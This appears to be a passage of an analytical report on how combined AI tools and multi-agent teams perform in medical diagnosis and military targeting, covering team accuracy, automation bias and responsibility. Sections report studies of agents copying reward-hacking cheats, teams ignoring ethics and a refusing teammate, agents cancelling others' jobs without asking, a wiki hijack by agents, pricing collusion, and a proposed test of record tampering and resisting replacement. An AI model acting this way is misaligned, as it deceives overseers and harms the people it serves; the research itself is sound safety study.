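| Agents repeat their initial views without adding evidence | 98.4% |
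| An agent gives general comments instead of specialist reasoning | 42.7% |
| The system trusts an agent's title instead of checking the evidence | 28.8% |
| The system recruits the wrong specialists | 22.7% (only systems that choose specialists case by case) |
| A conclusion changes between rounds without new information | 18.5% (only cases with several rounds to compare) |
| An agent reports something that the case does not support | 16.6% |
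| Agents leave a factual conflict unresolved | 9.3% |
| The final answer ignores contradictions in the reasoning behind it | 5.5% |
| A wrong majority overrides a correct minority | 5.1% |
| An agent ignores the image or other required input | 4.6% |

In one case, an agent chose the right answer but mistook a specimen label for a surgical clamp. The other agents built on this false description and unanimously chose a wrong answer. In another case, a radiology agent detected enlarged fluid-filled spaces in the brain, but the system kept the verdict of two agents that classified the spaces as normal. One system assigned radiologist, internist and surgeon agents to examine a tissue slide but did not include a pathologist agent.

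In about one case in twenty, a minority of the agents was correct but lost. This is a share of all cases, including those where the agents agreed from the start, so it doesn't show how often a correct minority loses when there is one. The rate was below 4% in the first round and 17% to 19% in later rounds. Longer discussion may have made the agents worse, but in several systems only cases without agreement go to another round, so the later rounds probably contain harder questions.

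The automated auditor's labels are also imperfect. Doctors checked 200 points where the auditor had reported a failure and 200 where it had not. They rejected 48 of the reported failures and found six that it had missed, so the rates for the most common failures are probably too high. Repetition is harmless when the first view is correct.

Discussion appears to have made little difference to accuracy on average. Across the 144 combinations of system, model and question set, the team did better than the same model working alone in 57, equally well in 17 and worse in 70. The teams' average accuracy was about 0.4 percentage points lower. Some differences were much larger. With Gemini 3 Flash, all six systems scored between 72% and 79% on one set of radiology questions, compared with 69% for the single model. With GPT-5.2, all six scored between 67% and 72% on questions about medical research,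 compared with 77% for the single model.

Every agent in a team used the same base model, so the "radiologist" and the "surgeon" were one model with different instructions. The audit is good evidence against treating their agreement as a second opinion. It is weaker evidence about a pipeline that combines an X-ray reader with a blood test, because those tools receive different data.

### Microsoft's simulated panel

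Microsoft's diagnostic coordinator, MAI-DxO, has produced the best-known results in favour of combining tools. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) describes its panel of five roles, all played by the same model. One role keeps a ranked list of possible diagnoses, another chooses tests, and a third looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis. The other two control costs and check the panel's work for consistency.

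The researchers turned 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into simulated consultations. The doctor or AI system being tested starts with two or three sentences about the patient, then asks questions and orders tests. One language model supplies the answers, generating plausible results for tests that the published case does not mention, and another judges the final diagnosis. The researchers estimated costs from a US price list. They tested 21 generalist doctors on the 56 most recent cases and the AI systems on all 304.

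| | Correct diagnoses | Estimated cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| Generalist doctors | 19.9% | $2,963 |
| OpenAI's o3 model alone | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| MAI-DxO using o3, with a budget | 79.9% | $2,396 |
| MAI-DxO using o3, without a budget | 81.9% | $4,735 |
| Several MAI-DxO panels, with another panel choosing the answer | 85.5% | $7,184 |

Nearly all of the advantage over the doctors came from the base model. With no budget limit, the coordinator raised o3's accuracy by only 3.3 percentage points, which was not statistically significant, but it cut costs by 40%. It helped weaker models more, and the average gain across models from several companies was 11 points. In one case, a hospital patient had drunk hand sanitiser. On its own, o3 pursued antibiotic poisoning as the cause, ordered a brain scan and other tests, and reached the wrong diagnosis at a cost of $3,431. The panel's questions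 included whether the patient had swallowed hand sanitiser, and it reached the right diagnosis for $795.

The comparison put the doctors at a disadvantage because they could not use reference works, search engines or colleagues. In ordinary practice they might also refer such patients to specialists. None of the 304 patients was healthy or had a harmless condition, so the researchers could not measure how often the system would diagnose a disease in somebody who had none.

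Microsoft published updated results for MAI-DxO in *Science* in October 2026. 박's *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개* (2026) reports that it was right in 83% of the journal cases, compared with 22% for unaided doctors and 36% for doctors who could use textbooks and the internet. On records of emergency admissions, it scored 80% and the doctors 47%, so its lead was smaller on patients more like those a hospital usually sees. Begeek's *DxO : l'IA de Microsoft affiche des résultats prometteurs pour le diagnostic médical* (2026) adds that performance depends heavily on the base model and that the gains are limited in emergencies. These are presumably gains over the same model alone, since the lead over the doctors was still large.

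These tests were also simulations and did not establish any effect on patients, as EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes. Microsoft has arranged a study at Beth Israel Deaconess that will compare the system's recommendations with doctors'. Outside researchers have also tested the design, again in simulation. *GraphDx* (2026), for example, ran MAI-DxO on three other base models in a different simulated clinic, as a comparison for its own system.

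Other medical experiments suggest that how a team of agents divides the work matters. *Multi-Agent Intelligence for Multidisciplinary Decision-Making in Gastrointestinal Oncology* (2025) had agents handle different kinds of evidence, such as scan reports. Experts rated the team's lists of possible diagnoses at 4.41 on average, compared with 3.61 for a single agent with the same base model and training. In *One Panel Does Not Fit All* (2026), a panel's score on diagnostic prediction rose from 64.8 with one specialist agent to 69.0 with three, but adding as many as four more brought no further gain. The researchers think the extra specialists mostly repeated views the panel already had.

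A fixed procedure may also work better than open discussion where medicine has clear rules. *Mapis* (2025) tested systems that diagnose polycystic ovary syndrome, a hormonal disorder. A general team of agents scored 67.8, while a single model that could look up documents scored 78.9. The paper's own team of agents, which followed a set clinical workflow, beat the best general team by 5.5 points.

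### Faster answers, but changing patients

Evidence is clearly easier to gather in medicine than in military targeting. Wong and colleagues collected data on 54,420 visits at one health system in two months. Four months after the strike on the school in Minab, American analysts had not begun the final stage of the standard damage review. Hospitals can also run randomised trials, which armed forces can hardly do with real strikes.

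The disadvantage is that a result may not stay true for long. During the first wave of COVID-19, the pattern of sepsis alerts changed so much that one hospital temporarily switched them off, according to ACP Internist. A targeting database also goes out of date, as it did in Minab, but buildings usually keep the same use for many years. An emergency department's patients can change within weeks, and its own tools add to the change.

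### A trial of the whole pipeline

A test on past patients could compare doctors' decisions with and without a combined list, but it could not show whether the list saves lives. That would take a trial with current patients, in hospitals that all have the same tools. Half of the hospitals would show the tools' outputs separately, and the other half would combine them into a ranked list. Wong and colleagues would have liked to test both sepsis models silently, but the hospitals depended on the alerts for patient care. The proposed trial would avoid this problem because every hospital would keep all its tools.

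Researchers should randomly assign whole hospitals instead of individual patients. Otherwise the same doctors would treat patients in both groups, and what they learned from the list would affect how they treated everyone else. The main outcome should be one that alerts cannot change merely by changing what gets recorded, such as death within 30 days. A diagnosis that depends on whether somebody ordered a culture would favour the hospitals with more alerts. Researchers should also follow patients near the bottom of the list, because a better average could hide harm to patients the list had moved down.

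The trial should have two phases. In the first, every tool would stay fixed. In the second, each group would retrain its tools on its own records, and the researchers would then measure the outcomes again. If the combined list saved lives in the first phase but lost its advantage in the second, feedback between the models would be a likely cause, though the researchers would have to rule out changes in the patients. Treating a small group of patients without any scores could help them do so.

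Such a trial would be large but possible. About 12% of the sepsis patients in Wong and colleagues' study died within 30 days. If patients' outcomes were independent, researchers would need about 16,000 sepsis patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 12% to 11%. But patients at the same hospital tend to have slightly similar outcomes, which increases the number needed. With a correlation of 0.005 and 500 sepsis patients per hospital, each group would need about 56,000 patients, or 112 hospitals. The trial would need 224 hospitals in total, fewer than a third of those that already use Epic's current sepsis model. The University of Michigan's hospital alone recorded 1,345 sepsis cases in four months.

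## How groups of models compare with a single model

A hospital could also replace its four tools with one general model that reads the X-ray, the blood test and the notes. Drexler's case for bounded services implies that dividing the work is safer. Researchers have compared divided and undivided systems, but most of their experiments use teams of general-purpose language models, each assigned a role. The results therefore apply to services that a coordinator directs, and much less to sensors or to classifiers that only return a number.

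### Which tasks suit a team

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tested 260 combinations of model, task and team structure. Each team had the same tools and total computing budget as a single agent. In the "independent" structure, agents worked separately and a program pasted their answers together. In the "centralised" structure, a coordinator assigned the work and checked it. Other teams debated as equals, or had both a coordinator and some direct discussion between agents.

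| Task | Success of one agent | Best team structure | Worst team structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web research | 32% | 35% | 21% |
| Work at a computer's command line | 34% | 35% | 28% |
| Financial analysis | 35% | 63% | 55% |
| Software repair | 52% | 51% | 44% |
| Crafting objects in Minecraft | 57% | 35% | 17% |
| Office tasks | 63% | 66% | 56% |

Financial analysis is easy to divide, because one agent can read the news while another reads company filings. The financial report that Tomašev and colleagues used to illustrate their patchwork AGI is therefore close to the best case for a team. Crafting in Minecraft is harder to divide, because each step depends on the one before. A single agent looked up a recipe, moved the materials and crafted the object in three turns. A team assigned one agent to the recipe and another to an inventory that every agent could already see, then used much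 of its budget on messages.

Kim and colleagues estimate that extra agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds at about 45% of a set of tasks. The study's office tasks are a small exception. The strongest models in the study were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Newer models exceed 45% on many more sets of tasks, so if the rule still holds, extra agents will help with fewer of them.

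The study is best known for finding that independent teams amplified errors 17.2 times and centralised teams 4.4 times. These figures estimate how much extra work coordination failures caused, based on records of what the agents wrote, and are not counts of wrong answers. Independent teams failed at 63% of tasks, about 1.2 times the 53% rate for single agents, and centralised teams failed about as often as single agents. The independent teams were also a weak test of groups, because nothing compared their answers or took a vote.

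Coordinators did make agents less likely to leave out a fact established earlier, such as the time of an X-ray, an error that matters for bed 12. Agents left out such facts in 16% to 25% of cases at baseline and in 8% under a coordinator.

### How teams fail

Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, compiled a catalogue of team failures called MAST. They analysed 1,642 traces, which are records of a team's messages and actions during one run, from seven frameworks for building teams. They distinguished 14 types of failure in three groups:

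| Group | Share of failures | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Design of the system | 44% | Repeating finished steps, ignoring the task's requirements, not noticing that the task is finished |
| Work between agents | 32% | Not asking for missing information, ignoring another agent's input |
| Checking the result | 24% | Stopping too early, checking incompletely or wrongly |

The catalogue covers only teams, but a single agent can also repeat a step or stop too early, so the catalogue is more useful as a list of failures to look for than as evidence that teams are worse. The models were also older, such as GPT-4o.

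The most common failures are not always the most harmful. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied the same categories to newer models. Gemini 3 Flash repeated steps in 71% of its failed runs and 59% of its successful ones, but it checked its results wrongly in 66% of failed runs and 14% of successful ones. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives an example of poor checking in a forecasting chain, where the later steps produced a confident probability without checking whether the earlier ones had found any real evidence.

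*Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) adds that MAST is based on teams that share a coordinator and workspace. Some failures in MAST, such as losing conversation history, do not arise when each agent keeps its own records, but other failures appear when agents serve different owners. A hospital that buys tools from several vendors would need to look for both kinds.

### When nobody has the job of checking the whole

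All these studies measured whether teams finish their tasks. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) also measured whether teams follow the ethical standards that developers trained into the agents. It compared single agents with teams on 12 tasks. In ten of them, the agents acted as consultants for clients whose aims invited misconduct, such as a bank that wanted higher profits from loans.

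Teams of agents served the client's aims better than single agents did, but followed ethical standards less closely. With Claude Opus 4.1, single agents scored 2.9 points higher than teams on a seven-point ethics scale. This was partly because single agents refused the work more often, but the gap was still 2.3 points when refusals were excluded. When one member of a team refused, the others stopped emailing it and carried on.

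Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, looked for the cause. In one of their tasks, agents wrote a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. Treatment cost $4,000 per patient and discharge cost $500. The instructions asked the agents to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost below $1,000. The agents could not do both, because 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis and the budget covered treatment for only 14. They had to either exceed the budget or risk lives by leaving patients with sepsis untreated.

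Either a single agent wrote the whole program, or a project manager divided it among eight coders who could not message one another. In a similar task, the program had to recommend news articles, and misinformation attracted more readers. The table shows how far the team's program fell behind the single agent's.

| Model | Share of sepsis cases caught | Share of recommended articles free of misinformation |
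|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 59 points lower | 3 points lower |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36 points lower | 17 points lower |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 35 points lower | 12 points lower |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1 point lower | 14 points lower |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 points lower | 15 points lower |

The most capable model, Mythos Preview, had the largest gap on one task and the smallest on the other. Testing the model on its own would not have predicted either result.

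Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, which psychologists first studied in bystanders who fail to help in an emergency because others are present. Coders in a team were less likely to run the finished program on real patients. When they saw it miss cases, they were more likely to ignore the problem or leave it to another agent. Across all five models, single agents caught 24 percentage points more cases than teams. The difference fell to 4 points after the researchers adjusted for whether anyone had tested the program, noticed the harm and tried to fix it. This doesn't prove that those behaviours caused the gap, because the researchers didn't assign them at random. On the news task, the same adjustment explained only about a sixth of the gap.

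The evidence on the remedies is better because the researchers did assign those at random. Naming one coder as safety lead, with authority to change any file, added 26 percentage points to the share of sepsis cases caught. A written safety specification from the project manager added 15 points. Using both added 32, which put the teams ahead of the ordinary single agent. Having coders review one another's work did not reliably help, even with instructions to look for dangers to patients. On the news task, the safety lead and the specification together closed about two-thirds of the gap.

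These results expose a weakness in the argument from bounded tasks. A coder responsible for one module has no reason to take over the hospital, but also little reason to find out how the finished program affects patients. In the invented emergency department, none of the four tools compares the urgency list with what happens to the patients later. However, the experiment forced a choice between two goals, so it measured priorities as much as mistakes. A team with only the safety goal might have done as well as a single agent.

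### One agent each or one for everyone

In many workplaces, each person will have a separate AI assistant. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared this arrangement with a single agent that serves everyone. It used 77 scenarios across four settings in which people shared something scarce, such as a computing budget or a clinic's calendar. The single agent produced better results for the group in every setting.

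When four to sixteen researchers shared an overnight computing budget, a single Claude Opus 5 agent achieved 64% of the best possible value, compared with 30% for separate Opus 5 agents that could send messages and 7% for those that could not. Many agents in large teams did nothing. The share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen. Agents built on GPT and Qwen models often cancelled or cut back other people's computing jobs without asking. Those runs usually scored higher, so the group's total did not show the effect on the people who lost their jobs in the queue.

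Urgent patients called a fully booked clinic, a setting that resembles an emergency department. A booking counted as a success only if the urgent patient got an appointment in time and the displaced patient got a new one. A single Opus 5 agent handling all callers succeeded for 84% of patients, compared with 71% for separate agents. In 80% of the failures where patients had given their details over several calls, an agent eventually had every fact showing that the case was urgent, but the patient still had no appointment. Agents that could only read shared notes succeeded for 81% of patients, compared with 70% for agents that could also send messages, counting only runs that both kinds of team completed.

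Three added instructions, including one not to offer urgent patients only a place on a waiting list, raised the separate agents to 95%. Paliskara and colleagues compare this with the single agent's 84%, but the single agent apparently did not have the added instructions. The results therefore don't show that a well-instructed team is better than a well-instructed single agent, though they do show that instructions can matter more than structure.

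The study applies only partly to a decision picture, because the image reader and the laboratory score do not act on behalf of competing patients. The study's setup is closer to a hospital where each ward has its own assistant that requests beds.

### How cheating spreads

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied whether agents copy one another's misconduct. The experiments used programming problems with one faulty test, which no correct program could pass. The instructions told agents to report the problem if they could not complete the task. They also told agents not to write code that merely satisfied the test, so an agent that did so had cheated.

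When GPT-5.6 Luna agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams with a shared record of everyone's code, 94% of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked "accepted", compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. In later experiments, planting a single accepted cheat in the record raised cheating from 44% to 96% for Luna and from 17% to 58% for GPT-5.6 Terra. It did not raise cheating for Claude Opus 5.5, which reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

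Luna cheated 44% of the time without any cheat in view because the instructions for teams said that code which passed the visible tests would be accepted. When single agents read that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated. A single agent can therefore cheat too, and a badly worded rule can cause some of the same harm as a bad example.

Rejecting a cheat did not always stop other agents from copying it. An AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw the cheat in the record cheated too. Warnings from honest agents worked well if they came early. After a warning, 20% of agents copied a cheat that had no label, but 82% copied one marked as accepted in the record.

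Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the code of six neighbours. Each network had one planted cheater. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. When the networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule, so the cheating did not always last.

An image-reading model that only returns a probability cannot copy a shortcut from another model, but a coordinator that reads earlier cases could learn from them that skipping the blood test is acceptable.

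### Outcomes that no tool was told to seek

The agents in these teams could all read instructions and plan, but much simpler programs can also produce a joint result that nobody requested. In 2020 the economist Emilio Calvano and colleagues published a simulation in which learning programs set prices for competing sellers. Each program was designed only to increase its own seller's profit, and the programs could not exchange messages. They still learned to keep prices above the competitive level. If one cut its price, the others cut theirs for a while and then gradually raised them again, which made cutting unprofitable.

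Stephanie Assad and colleagues looked for the same effect at German petrol stations, where such software became widely available in about 2017. In places with two competing stations, profit margins rose only if both had adopted it. This pattern is hard to explain by better forecasting alone. However, the evidence is less direct than in the simulation, because the researchers inferred which stations used the software from changes in how they set prices.

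Pricing programs compete, and nobody combines their outputs into one picture. They also interact repeatedly, see one another's prices and learn from the results. An image reader, by contrast, is not rewarded when the laboratory score changes. But a hospital could create a similar situation by continually retraining all its tools to reduce the average waiting time. The image reader could lower the average by calling fewer X-rays suspicious, and the summariser could do so by leaving out symptoms that lead to more tests. Retraining would reinforce this behaviour as long as the average kept falling, even though no tool had the goal of hiding illness.

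Models can produce an unwanted joint result even when they are not competing. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) reports an experiment in which each agent in a group of nine chose a service to send a request to. The services could complete eight requests per group, but after the agents shared a record of past successes, they left some of that capacity unused. In two models, giving the agents in a group different random numbers produced markedly better results than giving them all the same one, even though the agents chose each service about equally often overall. The shared number had led too many agents to choose the same service at once.

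### Drexler's conditions and the risks of one agent

Drexler's conditions for preventing collusion are different systems with opposing jobs, little memory and few communication channels. Most of these teams used the same model in every role and had a common goal and a shared workspace, so their failures do not refute his argument.

Some of the experiments varied a single condition, with mixed results. Limiting memory reduced cheating in Vaid's study. Agents that saw an accepted cheat and then started another problem in the same conversation cheated on the new problem 70% of the time, compared with 39% when a fresh agent took over with only written notes and 32% among agents that had never seen a cheat. Critics also helped if they spoke before the system accepted the cheat. The effect of mixing different models is less clear. Kim and colleagues found that mixing models in centralised teams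 lowered success in web research by about 13 points compared with using the strong model throughout. However, the reviewer that rejected nearly every cheat was the same model as the agents it reviewed, so similarity does not always make a checker lenient.

None of these comparisons measured the danger that Drexler most wanted to avoid, that a single agent might have a hidden aim of its own. Srinivasan and colleagues treated the single agent's behaviour as the standard for teams to match. That is reasonable if the agent has good aims, but a team that matched an agent with a hidden aim would have the same problem.

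The best remedy in the study was a safety lead that understood the whole system and could change any file in it. This gives up part of what bounded services are meant to provide, because an agent with that knowledge and authority is as well placed to insert a dangerous program as to catch one. A hospital could reduce the risk by letting the lead test everything and stop a release, but not change the code. The study did not test a lead with only those powers.

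Dividing work among agents does not remove agentic risk. Paliskara and colleagues cite a 2026 incident in which a group of OpenAI's agents hijacked a public wiki. Those were general agents with internet access, which a set of bounded tools would not have.

### One agent and bounded tools on the same task

A direct test would give the same high-stakes task to one agent and to a set of bounded tools of equal ability, then score both for ordinary errors and for goal-seeking behaviour. No study described here does this. Researchers could use a simulated emergency department with patients whose diagnoses they know. The agent would see all the records, order tests and update the urgency list. The tools would use the same underlying model and computing budget, but each would do one job and keep no memory between patients, and an ordinary program would combine their results. A third version could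 replace that program with a language-model coordinator, to test whether this reintroduces goal-seeking behaviour.

To make the abilities equal, researchers would have to check that the agent reads X-rays and blood results as accurately as the tools do. They would also have to give all three versions the same safety instructions, which the clinic comparison apparently did not do.

Ordinary errors are easy to score, but to measure goal-seeking, researchers would need to build temptations into the test. For example, the system might be able to shorten recorded waiting times by falsely marking patients as seen, obtain a staff password it did not need, or delay its own replacement. Tools that can only return a number would pass automatically, so the informative results would be how the coordinator behaved and how many diagnoses were missed because of the restrictions. Rare behaviour would also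 take many runs to detect. If an agent tampered with records once in 1,000 runs, researchers would need about 3,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

Suppose the agent missed 20 infections per 1,000 patients and tampered with records in one run in 500, while the tools missed 30 and never tampered. The hospital would then know that using the tools to avoid tampering means missing ten more infections per 1,000 patients. It could look for a way to prevent tampering with fewer missed infections, such as using an agent that cannot edit the records.

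## Whether anyone can check or answer for a combined decision

The doctor who reads an urgency list and the commander who approves a strike are supposed to catch the tools' mistakes. They can do so only if the display gives them a reason to doubt it and they have time to act on that doubt. If they miss a mistake, they are also the most likely to take the blame, even when someone else could have prevented it more easily.

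### How people respond to wrong advice

Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. People act on wrong advice, or they overlook a problem because the machine raised no alarm.

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed was from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

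| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These figures compare right suggestions with wrong ones, so they do not show how the radiologists would have done alone. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, adds that the AI was simulated and that the percentages do not apply directly to practice. A hospital would also probably not keep a tool that was wrong about three images in ten.

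Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, tested readers with and without a real AI product. Ten breast-screening readers in the British health service, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms alone and again with AI six weeks later. A typical reader caught 71% of the 14 cancers the AI missed when reading alone, but 39% when reading with the AI. Eye tracking showed that readers fixed their gaze on these images slightly less often when they had the AI. But on the 14 images where the AI raised a false alarm, the share that readers correctly cleared rose from 21% to 39%. Readers seem to have coped better with a wrong mark than with a missing one, though seeing the same images twice could explain some of the change.

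How much these losses matter depends on how often the AI is wrong. Suppose it finds 90 of 100 cancers. At the rates in this study, readers would catch about seven of the other ten without the AI and about four with it. Any cancers among the 90 that readers find only because of the AI would offset those three extra misses. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) quotes an editorial that recommends each hospital regularly test its AI on a separate set of local cases, because readers used to good performance may not notice when an update makes the AI worse.

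Experience protected readers better in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, a study of brain scans. When the AI wrongly marked a bulging artery, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in 7 of 30 readings, compared with 19 of 30 without AI. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings both with and without AI. The study had only nine readers, so this is weak evidence that the AI's errors don't affect experts.

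### Soldiers and civilians

In the largest experiment, reported in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), 9,000 adults in nine countries had ten seconds or less to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. They then received advice that was randomly right or wrong, supposedly from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answers. They did so 23% of the time. After advice from an algorithm, the estimated chance of switching was 20% for people with the least background in AI, 25% for those with a little more, and 16% for those with the most.

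However, switching does not show that participants were misled. In the practice rounds, they identified an average of 2.65 aircraft out of five, barely better than chance, and people who are guessing have good reason to take advice.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 civilians of similar age and education. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the advice against the picture, the cadets switched to an algorithm's wrong advice an estimated 8% of the time and the civilians 18%. The number of trials suggests that these rates include people who had already given the wrong answer and so had nothing to change. If so, both figures understate how often bad advice overturned a correct judgement.

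Kahn and colleagues think that military training and education about AI may explain the difference, though they cannot prove it. Cadets switched nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as thoroughly tested, while the description made almost no difference to the civilians. This is encouraging for armed forces, but the cadets were students taking a twelve-minute survey, with no pressure to approve the next target. Kahn and colleagues also cite a review that found more automation bias with constantly accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied, so improving a tool may make its remaining errors harder to catch.

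People can also trust a machine too little. Kahn and colleagues regard the *Vincennes* disaster as an example, although Crootof attributes it to automation bias. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* describes a trial in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, even though the model did well on its own.

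### What a single score hides

In all of these experiments, people had one adviser at a time. A decision picture combines several, and it can hide the disagreement that would have prompted a check. Suppose the urgency list shows the average of the image reader's and the laboratory's probabilities. The patient in bed 12, with 67% from an X-ray taken at six and 14% from blood drawn at nine, gets a score of about 41%. A patient in bed 14 with 41% and 40%, both from the past half-hour, gets the same score. The two estimates are close for bed 14 and far apart for bed 12, but the doctor sees only two equal scores. Woodcock and Dorsey say that integrated displays used in targeting similarly conceal many layers of computation and make it hard for operators to question where data came from.

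Two experiments from 2026 came closer to testing this. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) gave people a panel of AI advisers for tasks that included predicting whether offenders would reoffend. With three advisers, people relied more on the panel when it was unanimous. This improved their accuracy in two of the three tasks. When the advisers disagreed, people were less willing to follow the majority but did not necessarily make better decisions.

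*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) compared a combined recommendation with the same recommendation split by type of evidence, such as the image-based assessment. People followed the advice more often when the display showed that the parts agreed, but showing disagreement made no difference. This counts against showing doctors the separate outputs as a cure for automation bias, since the extra information only made people more confident. The researchers suggest that participants may not have known what the disagreement meant. The interface displayed the conflict without explaining it, whereas a doctor might know that a recent blood test should count for more than an old X-ray.

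Neither experiment used a list or map built from several working tools whose outputs differed in age and sometimes shared an origin. There is good evidence that people make mistakes by following a single tool, and a plausible argument that combined pictures make this worse, but no direct measurement of how much worse.

### How long there is to look

A person who does doubt the picture needs time to open the evidence behind it. If reviewers share the work equally,

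> minutes per item = reviewers on duty × 60 / items per hour

Woodcock and Dorsey cite reports that about 5,000 targets were struck in 96 hours early in the campaign, and that the Pentagon aimed to generate up to 1,000 targets an hour. By late March, the pace was 300 to 500 a day, according to a CSIS report cited in the introduction to Boothby (2026), *The 28 February 2026 Minab School Attack*. The table uses 20 reviewers because the Maven cell in the army's exercises was that size.

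| Pace | Time per target for one approving officer | Time per target for 20 reviewers | Reviewers needed for a 15-minute check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 a day | 2.9 minutes | 58 minutes | About 5 |
| 5,000 in 96 hours | 69 seconds | 23 minutes | About 13 |
| 1,000 an hour | 3.6 seconds | 72 seconds | 250 |

These figures assume that reviewers work around the clock without breaks and do nothing else. With three shifts, a 15-minute check at the pace of the war's first days would take about 40 people. That is a small number for such a campaign, so the pace alone did not make a check impossible. Planners also had years before the war to check fixed targets. But a single officer at the end of the process could not have done a 15-minute check's work in 69 seconds. If a system generated 1,000 targets an hour, a force would have to strike only a fraction of them, hire hundreds of reviewers, or approve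 targets that nobody had examined.

The arithmetic is similar in a hospital. Suppose the emergency department's tools produce 240 alerts a day and the senior doctors have a total of four hours to review them, or one minute per alert. In a study reported by Diagnostic Imaging (2025), 12 radiologists spent about 30 seconds on each screening mammogram, with or without AI. If a chest X-ray takes as long, the doctor has 30 seconds left to open the blood results and look at the times. For most alerts, the doctor can only read the list and agree, even if the hospital calls this human oversight.

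### Many hands

Suppose the patient in bed 13 had a worse infection and died while the doctor was examining the patient in bed 12. Everyone involved did something fairly ordinary, and each can blame the others. An engineer at one vendor chose the threshold that turned 67% into the word "infection", and the junior doctor copied that word into the notes. Another vendor's summariser left out the time of the X-ray. A manager bought the tools and had them connected, and the senior doctor followed the list.

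When many people contribute to a public decision, it becomes hard to say who is morally responsible for it. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands in 1980, when writing about government officials. In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea to computing. She listed it first among four barriers to accountability, as Singhal (2026) recounts in *The Conscience Fallacy*; another was the habit of blaming the computer. Tomašev and colleagues expect the same problem to make accountability hard to track in large networks of AI agents.

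In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias described the responsibility gap, in which nobody qualifies for blame. We normally hold people responsible for a machine if they could control it and foresee what it would do. A machine that learns may behave in ways that neither its maker nor its operator could predict, so it seems unfair to blame either of them, and there may be nobody else. This differs from the problem of many hands, in which there are too many candidates for blame.

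Somebody usually gets blamed anyway. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) called this person a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone takes the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Similarly, the human nearest to an automated system may take the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent, which protects the system and its makers. Elish's examples include Three Mile Island, where the operators took much of the blame for an accident in which the instruments had misled them. The senior doctor with one minute per alert is in a similar position, because they had formally approved a list they had no real chance to check.

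### The reply that someone decided to join the tools

Organisations divided work among many people long before AI, and they dealt with the question of responsibility by giving each person a duty. A surgical team makes somebody count the instruments, and an airline makes a named engineer sign for a repair. Thompson argued that officials should answer for their own contributions, and he rejected both putting all the blame on the person at the top and spreading it over everyone.

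Joining tools also involves decisions. Somebody chose to pass on a word instead of a probability, somebody accepted a summary without times, and somebody signed the contract that connected the summariser to the ranker. These people could have known what they were leaving out. For bed 12, there is no responsibility gap in Matthias's sense, because every step that went wrong was a design choice that a competent engineer could have questioned beforehand.

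The reply is weaker where learned models interact in ways that nobody chose, as when a more accurate image reader makes the laboratory score worse. Even then, the hospital decided whether to test the whole list after the upgrade, and failing to run an obvious test is a familiar kind of fault. But if the hospital ran every reasonable test and the list still failed, blame may be the wrong remedy. The family needs compensation and somebody needs to repair the system, and neither requires proof that anyone behaved badly. Nissenbaum therefore recommended strict liability for defective software, under which a maker pays for harm from a defect without proof that the maker was careless.

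Dividing duties also fails if everyone relies on the same faulty record. *When Intelligence Fails* (Orenstein, 2026), a legal analysis of the Minab strike for Just Security, explains that American targeting officers, military lawyers and the approving commander all share responsibility for verifying a target, and that a lawyer takes part at every level of command. But a legal review that starts from an outdated classification would not reveal that the classification is outdated. Orenstein, a retired army lawyer, considers this a sign of systemic rather than individual failure. The reviewers relied on a common source, like the tools that vote for urgency based on the same X-ray.

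### European rules on supply chains and defective products

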